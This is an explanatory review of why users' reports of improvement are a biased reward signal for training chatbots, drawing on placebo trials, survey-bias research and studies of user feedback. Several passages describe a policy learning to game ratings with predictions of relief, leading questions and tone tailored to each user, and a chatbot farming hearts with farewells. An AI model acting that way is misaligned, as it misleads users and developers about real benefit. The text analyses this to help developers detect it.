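A patient's belief about which treatment they received can predict their outcome better than the treatment itself. Fassi, Hochman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed four studies of brain stimulation, with 387 participants in total, in *The importance of individual beliefs in assessing treatment efficacy*. In the largest study of patients, 121 people with hard-to-treat depression received either magnetic stimulation or a sham version designed to feel similar. After six weeks, those who believed they had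 received the real treatment had improved 6.7 points more on a standard depression scale than those who believed they had received the sham. Adding the actual treatment to a statistical model that already included this belief did not improve the model's fit.

However, the patients gave their guess at the end of the trial, when anyone who felt better had good reason to guess that the treatment was real. In another of the four studies, 52 older patients guessed after the first week, before their symptoms had changed much. Patients who received real stimulation but believed it was a sham improved most steeply. Believing that the treatment was real was no longer associated with improvement, but Fassi and colleagues still think that beliefs influenced the outcomes in that study, because the beliefs came first.

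A user whose mood lifts for an unrelated reason may conclude that the chatbot is good and rate it highly. A developer who wants to know how much users' expectations matter should therefore ask about them before the chatbot's first reply.

### What people expect of AI

The best-known experiment on expectations of chatbots used software that is now obsolete. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) had people talk to a mental health companion for about half an hour. The researchers randomly assigned 310 participants to three groups (MIT News, *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*). They told one group that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it had no motives, and the third that it had bad intentions and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based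 on GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

Participants used the same chatbot after reading a description of it as caring, neutral or manipulative. In the caring group, 88% believed the description, compared with 79% in the neutral group and 44% in the manipulative group. The caring group rated the chatbot's mental health advice more highly. They also wrote more positive messages, which made the replies more positive, and the gap in tone between the groups widened as the conversations went on. In the manipulative group, the tone became more negative.

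That feedback matters to developers who use a change in sentiment as a reward. If two users brought the same problem to the same model, the tone of the one with more faith in AI would improve more. But the findings concern how people rated and addressed the chatbot, so they don't show that anyone in the caring group felt better.

It is hard to know how large the effect would be with current models. The effect was stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, which suggests that expectations matter more when the chatbot is more capable. But many people now have years of experience with chatbots, so a one-sentence introduction may influence them less than it did in 2023.

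Later work has examined expectations created by the AI's own writing. Blease (2025), in *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning*, argues that fast, fluent and confident text can make a system seem competent, that expressions of empathy can add to the effect, and that both could strengthen placebo effects in mental health care. The same features could also produce nocebo effects, where negative expectations make people feel worse. Some users find an agreeable chatbot obsequious, and others worry about its errors. Blease notes that direct evidence is lacking. In one study the article describes, AI-written messages made people feel more understood than human-written ones, but the effect shrank once people learned the source.

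In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 participants chose between a powerful language model and a smaller one that used less energy. Those who chose the "eco-friendly" model were less satisfied and rated its quality lower, which Klesel and Messer call a placebo effect. But because participants chose for themselves, those who picked the smaller model may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

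In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants did a computer task with or without help from a supposed AI that was a placebo. They expected to do better with the AI but afterwards rated the task as no less demanding with it. Most still said they had noticed some AI support, and they generally described it favourably. A developer who collected only their comments would have concluded that the AI helped.

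### Answers that please whoever is asking

People in an experiment usually try to work out what it is about, and many then behave as they think the researcher wants. In 1962 the psychiatrist Martin Orne introduced the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that guide them, which include the wording of the instructions, the setting and the researcher's manner. For example, "Does that feel better?" makes the hoped-for answer more obvious than "How are you feeling now, compared with when we started?"

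People give kinder answers about an interviewer when that interviewer asks the questions than when someone else does. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether they do the same with a computer. Thirty participants worked with a computer and then evaluated it on that computer, on an identical one, or on paper. Those who answered on the computer they had worked with were more positive.

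*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure. The computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture, set a test, and told everyone they had got 8 of the 12 questions right. It also praised its own teaching, so that the polite answer would be obvious. The average evaluation was 5.6 when students gave it on the same computer and 4.5 when they gave it on the other one, with ten people in each group.

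Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people and found no difference, with an average rating of 5.7 on both computers. She suggests that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new. She also mentions that participants may now assume all computers are connected, and so may have been polite to both. The averages fit this second explanation, since both are close to the polite score in the original experiment, but different people in different decades may use a rating scale differently.

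The failed replication is weaker evidence about chatbots than about desktop computers. To make the test strict, both experiments used a computer that never called itself "I", had no name or voice, and expressed no feelings. A chatbot for emotional support shows most of these human traits in its first reply. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts for this reason that people will respond socially to chatbots, despite Heyselaar's result. But people may still be less polite to software than to each other. In an experiment by Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), participants made more effort to appease or defer to an interviewer they thought was human than to one they thought was a computer.

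A chatbot's politeness also affects how users rate it. The review *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* notes that people prefer computers that flatter them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which machines that followed social etiquette improved users' satisfaction and their performance on the task. Some of the extra satisfaction with a polite chatbot may therefore reflect real benefit to the user.

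### Who answers, and what silence means

Reports come only from users who choose to give them. A user who reports nothing may have got what they needed, lost interest, been interrupted or given up in despair.

Expectations may affect who stays in a conversation long enough to report whether they feel better. *A Scoping Review of Amenable Patient-Specific Predictors of Treatment Failure* found studies in which depressed patients with lower expectations were more likely to drop out, but in several other studies expectations did not predict treatment failure. If users with low expectations also leave chats early, a question at the end will reach mostly those with higher expectations. A model that sounds hopeful may also keep more people in the chat until the question appears.

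When users choose whether to give feedback, the ratings can mislead a developer even if every rating is honest. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 1,000 users to each of two models. Model A helps 600 of its users and Model B helps 500, but B is warmer. B's satisfied users are more likely than A's to tap the thumbs-up, and its disappointed users are more likely to leave without rating it because a thumbs-down would feel unkind. B can then get better ratings than A despite helping fewer users.

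| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users it helped | 600 | 500 |
| Helped users who answer (thumbs-up) | 60 (10%) | 75 (15%) |
| Other users who answer (thumbs-down) | 40 (10%) | 20 (4%) |
| Share of answers that are positive | 60% | 79% |
| Positive answers per 1,000 users | 60 | 75 |

If the developer ignores silent users, Model B scores higher, 79% to 60%. B also scores higher, 75 to 60, if silence counts as 0, as Han and colleagues counted messages without a heart. Yet B helped 100 fewer people. Without further assumptions, the developer can learn very little about the true numbers from the answers. Model A might have helped any number of its 900 silent users, so the total number it helped could be anywhere from 60 to 960. For Model B, the total could be from 75 to 980.

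### Why random assignment does not remove these biases

Random assignment balances whatever users bring with them. Some people trust AI, have seen the company's advertisements or thank everyone they deal with, and on average each model gets the same share of them. But the users in the table decided whether to answer after they had read the model's replies, and by then the two groups had been through different conversations. The same goes for any hope or sense of obligation that the replies create. If everyone answers, the comparison between two versions of a model comes down to

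average reported change with A − average reported change with B = difference in benefit + difference in expectancy effect + difference in reporting bias.

Change that would have happened anyway has dropped out, and noise shrinks as the number of users grows. The effects of expectation and politeness remain because what the model says can cause them.

For example, suppose version A's good questions lower distress by 1.0 points and version B's weaker ones lower it by 0.7. But B also begins with "most people feel lighter after ten minutes of this", which makes users feel 0.3 points better, and ends with "does that feel better?", which takes another 0.3 points off their answers without changing how they feel. Users of both versions arrive with ratings above 7, so, as in the earlier calculation, they would report a fall of 1.55 points even with no help. The average reported fall is 2.55 points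 with A and 2.85 with B. A developer with 1,000 users per version would probably detect the difference and choose B, and one with a million per version almost certainly would.

It is debatable whether the 0.3 points of real relief from the prediction should count in B's favour, and a later section discusses this. The 0.3 points from the closing question reflect no benefit to anyone. A reward model fitted to the ratings cannot distinguish the two gains, so it will score both the prediction and the closing question highly.

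Pairwise comparisons don't solve the problem either, because any difference between two replies can still affect the choice, including a confident prediction that appears in only one. Someone who chooses before trying either reply's advice can only judge which advice seems more likely to help.

During training, a few of the policy's responses will happen to predict relief or ask a leading question. If those responses score even slightly higher than others, such predictions and questions will become more common, as "bye" did in Meta's chatbot. This can happen without any intent to deceive. The effect on each user can also be small, because training adds up small advantages over many responses.

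Leading questions are especially effective at raising reward when the reward comes from users' spontaneous remarks. Few users write "thanks, that helped" unprompted, but many will type "yes, a bit" if the chatbot asks whether it helped. The question produces positive labels from users who would otherwise have said nothing, and it makes it awkward to say "no".

A trained policy might learn to match its tone to the user rather than become steadily more confident. Extra certainty did not increase relief in the remifentanil experiment, and some users distrust a chatbot that is too agreeable. Constantino and colleagues describe an experiment in which anxious people with high hopes did well only if a warm, enthusiastic therapist explained the treatment, and those with low hopes did well only with a cooler one. Users often reveal in their first message how hopeful they are, so a policy could learn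 to promise relief to those who welcome the promise and to sound more reserved with sceptics, raising the ratings of both.

Developers can have the interface, rather than the policy, ask the question in fixed, neutral words after every conversation. This prevents the policy from rewording the question, but users still answer it after reading everything the policy wrote, including any prediction of relief and any kindness that makes a low rating feel rude.

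## Do people who say they are better also measure as better?

Researchers can check people's reports of improvement against measurements of the same people that don't depend on their answers. They can measure objective outcomes, such as blood pressure, without a person's own report, which is their only source for subjective outcomes, such as pain. Studies that collected both kinds of outcome have often found that the two didn't match.

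### Inhalers with and without a drug

Asthma suits this comparison because a drug can widen the airways within minutes and a machine can measure how much air gets through. In *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011) randomised 46 patients who had responded to albuterol, a common asthma drug, in a screening test. Of these, 39 completed the study.

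Each patient was scheduled for 12 visits, in three rounds of four. Each round included an albuterol inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment, in random order, and patients did not know which inhaler contained the drug. At every visit the researchers measured how much air the patient could blow out in one second, once beforehand and then every 20 minutes for two hours. They also asked the patient to rate any improvement in symptoms from 0 (none) to 10 (complete), and converted the rating to a percentage.

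| | Rise in lung function | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 7.1% | 21% |
| Sham acupuncture | 7.3% | 46% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 45% |
| Albuterol inhaler | 20.1% | 50% |

The five-part equation from the first section can be used to interpret the lung-function results. The 7.1% rise without treatment would have happened anyway, and it includes any effect of repeating the test. The placebos added at most 0.4 percentage points, so expecting relief had almost no effect on the airways. The benefit of the drug itself was 12.6 points, the difference between albuterol and the placebo inhaler.

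The patients' ratings are harder to interpret. Some of the 21% improvement reported without treatment may be change that would have happened anyway, but the scale probably inflated it. Its lowest value was 0, so patients who felt worse could not report it, and random variation raised the average instead of cancelling out. The placebos added another 24 or 25 points. Since they had not widened the airways, these points must come from the expectancy effect, reporting bias or both. Despite its large benefit, albuterol scored only 5 points above the placebo inhaler's 45, a difference that could be due to chance. If these ratings were a training reward, the placebo inhaler would get 90% as much reward as albuterol.

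Wechsler and colleagues think reporting bias is unlikely to explain the placebo ratings. They argue that patients who got no treatment presumably expected no improvement and would have reported none if they wanted to please the researchers, yet they reported some. But patients may still have been polite at the other visits. A patient who assumes the researchers want treatment to beat no treatment can please them by giving low ratings after no treatment and high ones after an inhaler, which is the pattern the researchers found.

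The difference between drug and placebo may also have been small because the drug had little to relieve. The patients had stable asthma, and some may have had few symptoms while sitting in a clinic. The researchers can't tell, because they did not ask about symptoms before each treatment. They also suggest that patients may be poor at sensing changes in airflow.

Believing more strongly in a treatment did not lead patients to report more improvement. After sham acupuncture, 85% thought they had received a real treatment, compared with 66% after the placebo inhaler, but their ratings of improvement were nearly identical. However, in another trial that Wechsler and colleagues describe, with 610 asthma patients, an optimistic description of the treatment improved subjective but not objective outcomes in patients on a placebo. It improved neither in patients who received a real drug.

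### Placebos against no treatment in 202 trials

To find out whether asthma is typical, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche combined 202 trials that randomly assigned patients to a placebo or no treatment (*Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, 2010). The trials covered 60 conditions, from pain to seasickness. For outcomes measured on a scale, placebos improved patients' reports by 0.26 standard deviations and observers' reports by 0.13. The trials that Krogsbøll and colleagues combined imply a similar overall effect of 0.20.

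The size of the effect on observers' measurements depended on how much the patient had to take part.

| Type of outcome | Example | Advantage of placebo over no treatment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the patient | Pain | 0.26 |
| Reported by an observer, with the patient's cooperation | Blowing into a lung-function machine | 0.26 |
| Reported by an observer, without the patient's cooperation | Swelling | 0.12 |
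| Laboratory measurement | Blood sugar | −0.16 |

The 0.12 is small enough to be due to chance, and patients on placebos did slightly worse on laboratory measurements than untreated patients. But on tests that need the patient's cooperation, the placebo effect was as large as it was on patients' own reports. Not all such tests are affected, since Wechsler and colleagues found no placebo effect on lung function, which also takes cooperation to measure. Still, a developer who checked users' reports against a concentration test would have to consider that users who want the chatbot to have helped may try harder on the test.

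Untreated patients in these trials knew they were getting nothing, so Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche could not separate a real effect on symptoms from polite answers. They cite a review of pain experiments that concluded biased answers explained at least part of the effect. In 13 acupuncture trials, though, untreated patients took more painkillers than patients on a placebo, which may have made the placebo look less effective than it was.

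The placebo effect also seems to depend on what patients know about the trial. In 23 trials, researchers hid the possibility of a placebo and told patients they would get one of two real treatments or no treatment. The placebo effect in these trials was 0.39 standard deviations, about twice as large as in the others. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche noticed this only after they had planned their analysis, and the finding depends heavily on four German acupuncture trials.

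The review found no gap for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a smoker relapsed. Placebos reduced the risk of a bad result by about 7% whether the patient or an observer reported it. The evidence was also mediocre overall. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche judged only 16 of the 202 trials to have a low risk of bias.

### Placebo groups that improved on both measures

Other researchers have found placebo groups in which objective outcomes improved about as much as subjective ones. In *Assessment of Placebo Response in Objective and Subjective Outcome Measures*, Vollert, Cook and colleagues (2020) analysed 788 patients in the placebo groups of five rheumatoid arthritis trials. They reasoned that if the placebo response were mainly psychological, pain ratings should improve more than blood markers of inflammation. But after 12 weeks, pain had fallen by roughly a quarter, from 59 to about 45 on a 100-point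 scale, and two blood markers had fallen by about the same proportion.

This is compatible with the asthma trial, because the placebo response includes change that would have happened anyway. The arthritis trials had no untreated groups to show how large that change was. They admitted only patients with high levels of inflammation, so regression to the mean should have lowered the blood markers. Patients were also taking standard arthritis drugs, and patients in one trial were taking them for the first time. When Vollert and colleagues left that trial out, pain fell by only 7 points, but all three measures still improved. A developer who replaced users' ratings with an objective measure would avoid polite answers but still need a comparison group.

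Reports and measurements also agree less well for individual patients than they do on average. Improvement in pain had a correlation of only about 0.25 with improvement in the blood markers, and the patients who reported less pain were often not the ones whose inflammation had fallen. Some mismatch is expected, because pain and inflammation are different things, and even the two markers correlated at only 0.48 with each other. But each training label applies to a single conversation, so a developer can't rely on agreement between averages.

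Curie, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo Responses in Genetically Determined Intellectual Disability*, combined 22 trials in which 721 patients received a placebo. Most of the trials studied people with Down's syndrome or fragile X syndrome. "Subjective" outcomes were ratings by someone other than the patient, such as a parent or clinician, and "objective" outcomes were direct tests, such as a memory task. Ratings improved by 0.56 standard deviations and test results by 0.43, a difference that was not statistically significant.

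The two may still have improved by different amounts. The estimates are so uncertain that the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, a range that includes both no difference and a large one. Clinicians' overall impressions improved by 2.2 standard deviations, while memory improved by 0.17, attention by 0.06 and language by 0.02. This gap looks more like the asthma result, although only three trials recorded clinicians' impressions.

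Curie and colleagues argue that the patients would not have recovered on their own, since these genetic conditions don't go away. But some were babies whom researchers followed for two or three years, and babies with Down's syndrome learn new skills as they grow. Older patients may also do better on a test the second time they take it. Excluding the three trials with the largest improvements, two of which followed babies, reduces the overall improvement from 0.47 to 0.20 standard deviations.

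Parents and clinicians who expect a treatment to work may also behave differently toward the patient. This effect, which Curie and colleagues call "placebo-by-proxy", could improve both the ratings and the patient's actual abilities. The same could happen to a chatbot user whose friends are pleased to hear the user is getting help.

### Counselling and teaching

In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, people praised a programme that had not helped them. From 1939 to 1945, the programme sent counsellors to visit boys in Massachusetts who were at risk of delinquency, and arranged services such as tutoring and medical care. The organisers had matched 506 boys in pairs and randomly chosen one boy from each pair to get this help. According to Northeastern University, follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no difference in criminal behaviour between the two groups.

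The criminologist Joan McCord (1978) traced the men about thirty years after the programme ended. Around two-thirds of those who had received help said it had done them good. Yet the treated group were more likely than the control group to have committed two or more crimes, and they had more problems with alcohol and mental illness. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so some of the apparent harm may be due to chance. The evidence that the programme failed to reduce crime is stronger, because three follow-ups found no reduction.

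The men's answers may have been sincere. Someone who had a kind counsellor and stayed out of prison could easily credit the counsellor, without knowing how the boys who had no counsellor turned out. Developers should expect the same problem when they ask long-term users whether a chatbot has improved their lives.

Students also misjudge what has helped them. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned physics students to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to an active class, where they worked on problems themselves. The content and handouts were the same, and each student took one class of each kind. Students learned more in the active class but felt they had learned less.

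Deslauriers told The Hechinger Report that a star lecturer gives students the feeling of learning, but that the students won't remember the material an hour later. Students said in interviews that the active classes felt "disjointed" and that they worried nobody would correct their mistakes. They may have taken the effort of learning as a sign that they weren't learning.

This doesn't happen in every classroom. In the trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better judges of their own learning. In *Using an ACTIVE teaching format versus a standard lecture format*, doctors in training scored 11 percentage points higher on tests after active teaching but did not report a greater gain in knowledge. That comparison is weak because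 as few as four or five doctors took some of the tests after a standard lecture.

A tutoring chatbot can likewise explain an answer fluently or make the student work it out. If its users resemble the physics students, training on their reports of improvement would favour explanations even when working out the answer teaches more.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

In early 2025, experienced programmers also misjudged how much AI helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed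 it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The programmers recorded their own times, so the outcome was not fully objective. But a record of how long a task took is much easier to get right than an estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. The programmers had to make that estimate, while the researchers could instead compare the two randomly assigned groups of tasks.

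The slowdown does not describe current AI tools. METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 with more recent tools. Among ten programmers from the original study, AI appeared to cut task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Among 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

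Programmers who say AI speeds them up are therefore now probably right, but nobody knows whether their estimates of the speed-up are accurate. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found a median reported speed-up of 3 times. When METR asked about the value of the work, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR suggests that AI leads people to take on extra tasks that are quick to do with AI but not very valuable. A person who built an elaborate chart in ten minutes might count the days it would once have taken as time saved, even if the project didn't need a chart.

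METR looked closely at seven people who had answered two or more of the value questions with a figure of at least 10 times. It could find public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave the difficulty of getting accurate answers as one reason for putting little weight on a survey about the use of AI models.

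### How memory produces the gap

People need to remember how they were before to say how much they have improved, and the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) showed that this memory can be biased. They randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list, and asked them to rate their skills at the start. After the course, the students who had taken it remembered their original ratings as lower than they had been, while those on the waiting list did not. The course students also thought they had improved more than the waiting-list students thought they had, and expected better grades, but their grades were no better.

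Conway and Ross argued that people work out their past from their present state and their beliefs about how things change. For example, a user whose distress is 6 after a chat may assume that chats like this lower distress by two points, and so "remember" starting at 8. If memory worked entirely in this way, then

reported improvement = remembered start − present state = (present state + expected improvement) − present state = expected improvement.

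A user who has forgotten how they felt before a chat might guess by subtracting the improvement they expected from how they feel now. They would then report the expected improvement even if the chat had done nothing. Real memories are more accurate than this, especially after only a few minutes, but the more a user has forgotten, the more their answer depends on what they believe about chatbots.

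Such an error counts as reporting bias in the five-part equation, but unlike someone who is just being polite, the user believes the answer. Anonymous questionnaires and appeals for honesty therefore won't remove the error.

A rating of change can also be misleading if people mostly describe how they feel now. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues (1997) found that patients' ratings of how much they had changed tended to follow their present state much more closely than their starting state. An accurate rating of change should depend on both. If ratings before and after have the same spread and a correlation of r, the true fall in distress has a correlation of

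√((1 − r)/2)

with the rating before, and the same correlation with a minus sign with the rating after. With r = 0.6, as in the earlier example, these correlations are 0.45 and −0.45. If users' answers reflected only their present distress, the correlations would be −0.6 with the rating before and −1 with the rating after. People who started out more distressed would then tend to report less improvement, although they had really improved more.

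Suppose one user's distress falls from 8 to 5 and another's from 4 to 3. The first improved by three points and the second by one. But if the chatbot asks only "How much better do you feel?", the second user may report more improvement, because they are less distressed at the end. Labels based on such answers can therefore favour conversations with people who arrive fairly calm, whereas labels based on before-and-after ratings favour conversations with people who arrive very upset, as the second section showed.

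Developers can avoid relying on users' memory of how they felt by asking for a rating before the conversation and another after it. Wechsler and colleagues only asked patients how much they had changed, so some of the improvement reported after a placebo may have come from patients remembering their earlier symptoms as worse than they were. Paired ratings still have the biases described in the earlier sections, and after a ten-minute chat many users will remember their first rating and know what second rating would show improvement.

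### When the gap tends to be large

The gap between reported and measured improvement tends to be large when people have to judge what would have happened otherwise. The men from the Cambridge-Somerville programme couldn't see how their lives would have gone without it, and the programmers had never done the same task both with and without AI. A user asked "Did this help?" has the same problem, but can answer "How distressed are you now?" from what they feel at that moment.

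Reported and measured improvement are also more likely to differ when people can't perceive the outcome at the time. Asthma patients may not notice a change in airflow, and physics students can't tell during a lecture what they will remember next week. Much of the benefit a chatbot might provide, such as better sleep or a repaired friendship, comes after the conversation ends. By contrast, a user who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it before reporting whether the conversation helped. A later section covers trials that follow chatbot users for weeks, which can measure some of the delayed effects.

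Gaps between reported and measured improvement are most damaging for training when the less effective option feels more helpful. A gap of the same size for every reply would cancel out when developers compare replies. But a fluent lecture felt more useful than an active class that taught more, and a chatbot's replies can differ in the same way. One reply might assure a user that a colleague is in the wrong, while another helps the user plan a difficult conversation with that colleague. The reassurance is likely to feel better at the time, even if talking to the colleague would have ended the quarrel.

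## When is the user's own report the best evidence available?

Only the user can tell how much their headache hurts, how low their mood is or whether they felt understood. The user's report is the standard measure of these things, and other measures depend on it. In the remifentanil experiment, for example, researchers could learn about pain from the brain scans only because they could compare the scans with the volunteers' ratings. *Patient-reported outcomes to support medical product labeling claims* (2007), an article on how American regulators view patients' reports, describes some effects of an illness and its treatment as "known only to patients".

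Medical regulators accept patients' reports as evidence that a treatment works. *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), a US Food and Drug Administration guide for companies that test medical products, defines clinical benefit as "a positive effect on how an individual feels, functions, or survives". Patients' reports are often the only way to find out how they feel.

The FDA discourages companies from letting anyone else answer as if they were the patient. If a small child has an itch, the agency wants the parents to record how much the child scratches, not to guess how bad the itch is. A language model that estimates a user's distress from a transcript is making the same kind of guess. If users can answer for themselves, a developer who wants to know how distressed they are should ask them.

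### What regulators ask of a patient's report

The FDA's *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009) lists what the agency looks for in a questionnaire that a company uses to support a claim about a drug. The list isn't binding and doesn't cover chatbots, but most of it applies to any answer used as evidence of improvement.

A drug company has to specify what its questionnaire measures, and it can only make claims about that. For example, evidence that a drug reduces symptoms doesn't support a claim that patients cope better with daily life. A user's thumbs-up doesn't meet this standard, because it can mean that a response was correct, kind or funny, or that the user is saying goodbye.

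Patients should help to develop the questions, and interviews should confirm that they understand them as intended. Without that check, people can misread a scale, as the crowdworkers did who read a distress scale backwards. Patients whose condition hasn't changed should give similar answers on two occasions, and scores should detect worsening as readily as improvement. A user who feels worse can only withhold a heart, which most satisfied users also do. The FDA also wants everyone in a trial to keep answering, even after stopping the treatment, whereas chatbot users seldom give hearts.

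The FDA doesn't consider single, broad questions useful for supporting claims. Its 2025 guide does allow a single question about something narrow, such as a patient's worst pain in the past 24 hours. By that standard, "Did this help?" is too broad, but "How distressed are you right now, from 0 to 10?" might be acceptable. The FDA also advises against asking people to compare the present with the past, which the distress question doesn't do.

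The FDA suggests not showing patients their earlier answers if they might guess which treatment they are getting. But in a chat window, the user's first rating is normally still on the screen when the chatbot asks for a second.

A thumbs-up does meet the requirement that answering should take little effort. Erratic answers are less dangerous than biased ones. The FDA notes that an unreliable questionnaire tends to hide real effects and is unlikely to make a useless drug look effective. If users tapped the thumb at random, a developer would only need more data. Meta's developers had a worse problem, because users had a consistent reason to give hearts to farewells.

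### What users notice and model judges miss

Developers often use a language model to judge responses, which is cheaper than asking people. But a user knows what they meant by their question and what happened when they tried the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether users' complaints contain information that models lack.

The researchers took 500 hard questions on subjects such as programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, each with a different kind of mistake, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. In one example, a command that deletes inactive accounts becomes a command that deletes every account. Gemini also wrote a complaint for each faulty answer, explaining how to fix the mistake.

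A larger and a smaller model then revised each answer, once with the complaint and once without. They did the same with 1,000 real complaints from users' conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. It also compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The last column of the table covers only the cases where just the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, so Gemini should always have chosen that revision.

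| | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes, larger model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted mistakes, smaller model | Under 50% | About 80% | 81% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

In a simpler test, the judge could recognise the planted mistakes, choosing the original answer over its corrupted copy at least 96% of the time. But two revisions of the same answer differ in many ways besides the mistakes. Revisions made without the complaint contained more style changes, and the judge seems to have rewarded these.

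Models were also worse at judging problems they couldn't solve. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 88% of the time for problems it had been able to fix without the complaint, and 72% of the time for problems it had needed the complaint to fix.

The results for real complaints are less certain. The judge counted a problem as fixed if the revision did what the user had asked, even if the user was wrong. Its verdicts also agreed poorly with human annotators, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for the planted mistakes. The results for planted mistakes have a different weakness, because those complaints came from a model that knew exactly what was wrong, and real users often don't. The experiment shows that model judges overlook serious mistakes, and suggests that real users can point some of them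 out.

Even a complaint that indicated only that something was wrong, roughly equivalent to a thumbs-down, raised the share of fixed answers by 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one. That is about a third of the gain from a full explanation.

### Why another study found user feedback noisy

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reaches a less favourable conclusion. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without access to the complaint, and trained two small models on the rewrites. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. Using the complaints raised the MT-Bench score in three of four comparisons but lowered the WildBench score in all four, in one case from 52 to 32.

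Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute such results to poor judging. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 judged both benchmarks and, on one of them, gave higher scores to answers revised using complaints. Poor judging may still be part of the explanation, since models judge worst on problems that are hard for them, and WildBench is the harder benchmark. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues only had models revise answers and didn't train any on complaints, so they haven't shown that such training would improve a model.

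The researchers who ran the WildBench test suggest another reason. The test's questions state what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that reflected only one user's preferences, like the one about the vegan recipe, but the earlier study kept them.

Some of the noise also came from the software used to detect feedback. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every message in a conversation, only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback that human annotators found.

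### Complaints usually tell a developer more than praise

Users who complain often point to a fault that anyone can check in the text, while users who write "great, thanks" don't say what was good. Thanks are also weaker evidence than complaints because many people say thanks out of polite habit, but most need a reason to complain.

Suppose a chatbot helps 600 of 1,000 users. Of those it helps, 30% thank it and 1% complain. Of the other 400, 15% thank it and 20% complain. The chatbot receives 240 thank-yous, 180 of them from people it helped, so a thank-you raises the probability that it helped from 60% to 75%. It receives 86 complaints, 80 of them from people it didn't help, so a complaint raises the probability that it failed from 40% to 93%.

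Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused. Training models to prefer praised answers to criticised ones gave mixed results, and one of the two models got worse on WildBench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left praise out of their experiment, so their results provide no evidence that training on it helps.

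Complaints are less useful when the fault isn't visible in the text. The physics students who complained that active classes were disjointed learned more in those classes. Likewise, a user who complains that a chatbot asks too many hard questions about a quarrel may be objecting to questions that would have helped.

### What training on user feedback has achieved

Jin and colleagues trained a model on rewrites guided by users' follow-up messages. OpenAI's o3, acting as the judge, preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. Training on rewrites made without the follow-ups raised the figure to 46.3%. The users' messages therefore account for 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain, although using a model as the judge may understate their contribution.

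Ten participants each judged 50 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 72.6% of the time. They were judging answers to other people's questions, so they couldn't say whether the answers had helped the people who asked.

Some users gave harmful feedback or contradicted their earlier requests, and without filters to remove such feedback, the improvement shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Jin and colleagues also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but in that experiment simulated users pointed out errors that human annotators had already found.

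Han and colleagues have stronger evidence of what real users like, because they tested their models on live traffic, with about a million prompts for each version. The version that raised hearts by 28% had a 16% drop in its helpfulness score. Another version, which gave the heart score a third as much weight, raised hearts by 9.7% and had a 4% drop in helpfulness. Hearts are rare, so even the larger increase only took them from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages.

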